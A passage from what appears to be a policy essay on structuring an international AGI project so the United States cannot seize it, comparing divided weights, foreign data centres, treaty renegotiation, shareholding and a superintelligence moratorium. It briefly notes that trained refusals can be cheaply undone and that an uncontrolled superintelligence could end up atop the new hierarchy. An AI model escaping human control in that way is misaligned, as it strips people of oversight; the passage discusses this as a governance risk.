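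Dividing the weights works well for a model in storage. To run the model, however, the project has to use its weights, and half of the computers that run it would be in the United States. Special hardware might still keep the weights hidden, but all the founders would have to trust the people who made and operated it. The host could also train a new model with what its staff had learned. Dividing the weights would therefore be more likely to delay a seizure than to prevent one. Delay can still be valuable because, as Patell and Guest observe, a guarantee may need to last only until the strategic situation changes, for instance when other countries have caught up.

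The draft treaty also calls for principles that prevent the AI itself from being loyal to any single country or person. An AGI that refused to take part in a seizure would be a powerful safeguard, because the host would be relying on it for much of the work. Patell and Guest discuss a similar idea and list several obstacles. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, somebody with the weights can cheaply undo the training that produces refusals, and a model that behaves well might still help to build a successor that doesn't. Outsiders would also find it very hard to check that the host had no other model that would help with a seizure.

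All these measures would make a seizure less attractive. Foreign data centres are probably the best balance of effectiveness and feasibility, because their hosts would physically hold something valuable. But neither the kill switches nor the divided weights are in the draft treaty, so if governments signed it as written, only the division of computing power would remain.

### The right to renegotiate after AGI

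The draft treaty is an interim arrangement. Its members would settle the final terms no more than five years after the development of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat had a similar clause, which helped its weaker members because their alternatives were improving as the conference on final terms approached. The weaker members of an AGI project could expect their alternatives to get worse.

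Suppose the United States and its partners divide equally whatever their cooperation adds. If the United States could achieve 60 alone and 100 with its partners before AGI, the partners would add 40 and receive 20. If it could achieve 98 alone after AGI, they would add 2 and receive 1. The draft doesn't cover what would happen if the talks failed. If the interim terms stayed in force, the United States would keep its majority and have no reason to hurry.

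The five-year period could also start later than members expected. The draft defines AGI as a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks, at any level of expertise, more cheaply than people can, and it lets a committee of experts decide doubtful cases. A system that could automate most AI research but was still bad at plumbing or nursing might give its owner a decisive lead without meeting this definition, and five years would be a very long time after that point.

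Forethought has good reason to want interim terms, because nobody today can write sensible permanent rules for a world with AGI. But members could keep the flexibility and avoid the worst of the danger by holding the conference earlier. Forethought has also proposed a global convention that would begin when AI passed defined capability thresholds. The United States would pause frontier development for one month while governments drafted treaties. Holding the talks before AGI would leave the other countries with more leverage, but a month is very short. The talks on Intelsat's permanent terms took 27 months and dealt only with satellites.

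MacAskill and Moorhouse give a further reason to settle terms early. While neither the United States nor China knows who will develop superintelligence first, each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the resulting power and resources to a 20 percent chance of getting all of them. Once one has won, it has no reason to share. This is a good argument for a bargain between rivals, but it applies less well inside an American-led project, because the United States and New Zealand already know which of them would be the host.

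Americans are more uncertain about one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that nearly everyone in the United States might now agree to prevent any small group from taking complete control of the government, but that agreement will become harder as it becomes clear who stands to gain. Neither party knows who will be president when AGI arrives, so some members of Congress might welcome allied votes and foreign data centres as a check on a future president they feared. This uncertainty is probably a better source of support for the allies than American generosity, but they would have to act while it lasted.

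### Shares instead of treaty rights

Bostrom would avoid a treaty organisation. In his plan, which he calls open global investment, one or more companies develop AGI, most likely in the United States, and people and governments worldwide can buy shares in them. One country might be allowed to own up to 20 percent. The American government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, force foreigners to sell or impose special taxes. Expropriation, in which the government takes the company or its profits from the shareholders, would be equivalent to a seizure.

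Bostrom argues that American law protects property better than it protects treaties. If Congress passes a law that contradicts an earlier treaty, American courts follow the newer law. But the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, and foreign owners can sue. He gives the example of an 1868 treaty that promised the Sioux the Black Hills of South Dakota. The United States took the land in 1877, after prospectors found gold there, and the Supreme Court did not order compensation until 1980. He acknowledges that the protection of property has exceptions too. During the Great Depression, for example, the government cancelled promises to pay debts in gold.

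The plan's biggest advantage may be political, because if millions of Americans and many powerful investors owned shares alongside foreigners, an expropriation would hurt people who vote in American elections and lobby Washington. Under MacAskill's plan, the losers would mostly be foreign governments. Expropriating investors would also alarm everyone else who owned American shares and bonds, so the penalty would not depend only on cooperation in AI. But the power shift problem remains, because a country that AI had made immensely rich might no longer care whether foreigners invested in it.

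Shares would also protect income much better than control, so they would not be enough for a country that fears being left without AGI. Bostrom illustrates how a company could issue some shares with one vote each and others with a thousand. If 1 percent of the shares had a thousand votes each, their owners would have about 91 percent of the votes. Foreigners could then own most of the company but decide almost nothing. Even shareholders with a majority of the votes would have to obey the American government, which under this plan could still stop the company from selling its products abroad. When the United States restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, foreign customers lost access even though the government took nobody's shares.

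Bostrom recognises that the government might restrict sales on security grounds, and thinks AGI companies would be more tempting targets for nationalisation than arms manufacturers because they would have huge profits and few employees. He suggests protecting investors with data centres abroad and kill switches, so his plan relies in part on the same physical safeguards as MacAskill's. Critics say the plan would reward the founders and early investors of companies that increased the danger from AI, and that it changes little about the present situation. Bostrom replies that it is meant as a practical arrangement for the period before superintelligence, not as a way to govern what follows.

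His objections to a project modelled on Intelsat are also practical. Governments would need years to negotiate the treaty, many would struggle to pay for their part of the project, and existing AI companies might prefer to pursue AGI themselves rather than work as contractors. Buying shares would therefore be quicker, and allied governments could do so without giving up their own research. But for members worried mainly about decisions on how to use AGI, a treaty with a working founders' veto would offer protection that shares don't, at least until the United States was ready to break the treaty.

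### Stopping before the last round

Governments could also avoid a seizure by agreeing not to build the system yet. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for this because nobody knows how to make such a system share human values. If that is right, a state that seized the project might gain nothing. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence beyond human control could itself end up at the top of the new hierarchy. A government that took this danger seriously would have less reason to seize the project, but it might still do so if it thought it could manage the danger.

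Under such a halt, states would still deal with each other repeatedly. Each would need the others to keep to the agreement next year, so each would have something to lose by breaking it. Critics reply that every state would be tempted to continue in secret while the rest stopped. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choices of rival superpowers and finds that a mutual moratorium need not go against a state's own interest, so it might not depend on enforcement alone. It also notes that governments still lack good ways to verify agreements on AI.

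Weaker states would probably have little say in the terms. Under the proposed agreement, the United States and China are expected to lead, and to have enough influence to bring in nearly all other countries, even reluctant ones. That resembles the founding of the WTO, when two leading traders agreed on a package and the rest had to accept it. But as long as the halt lasted, a seizure would threaten weaker states less, and their chips, machines and inspectors would keep their value.
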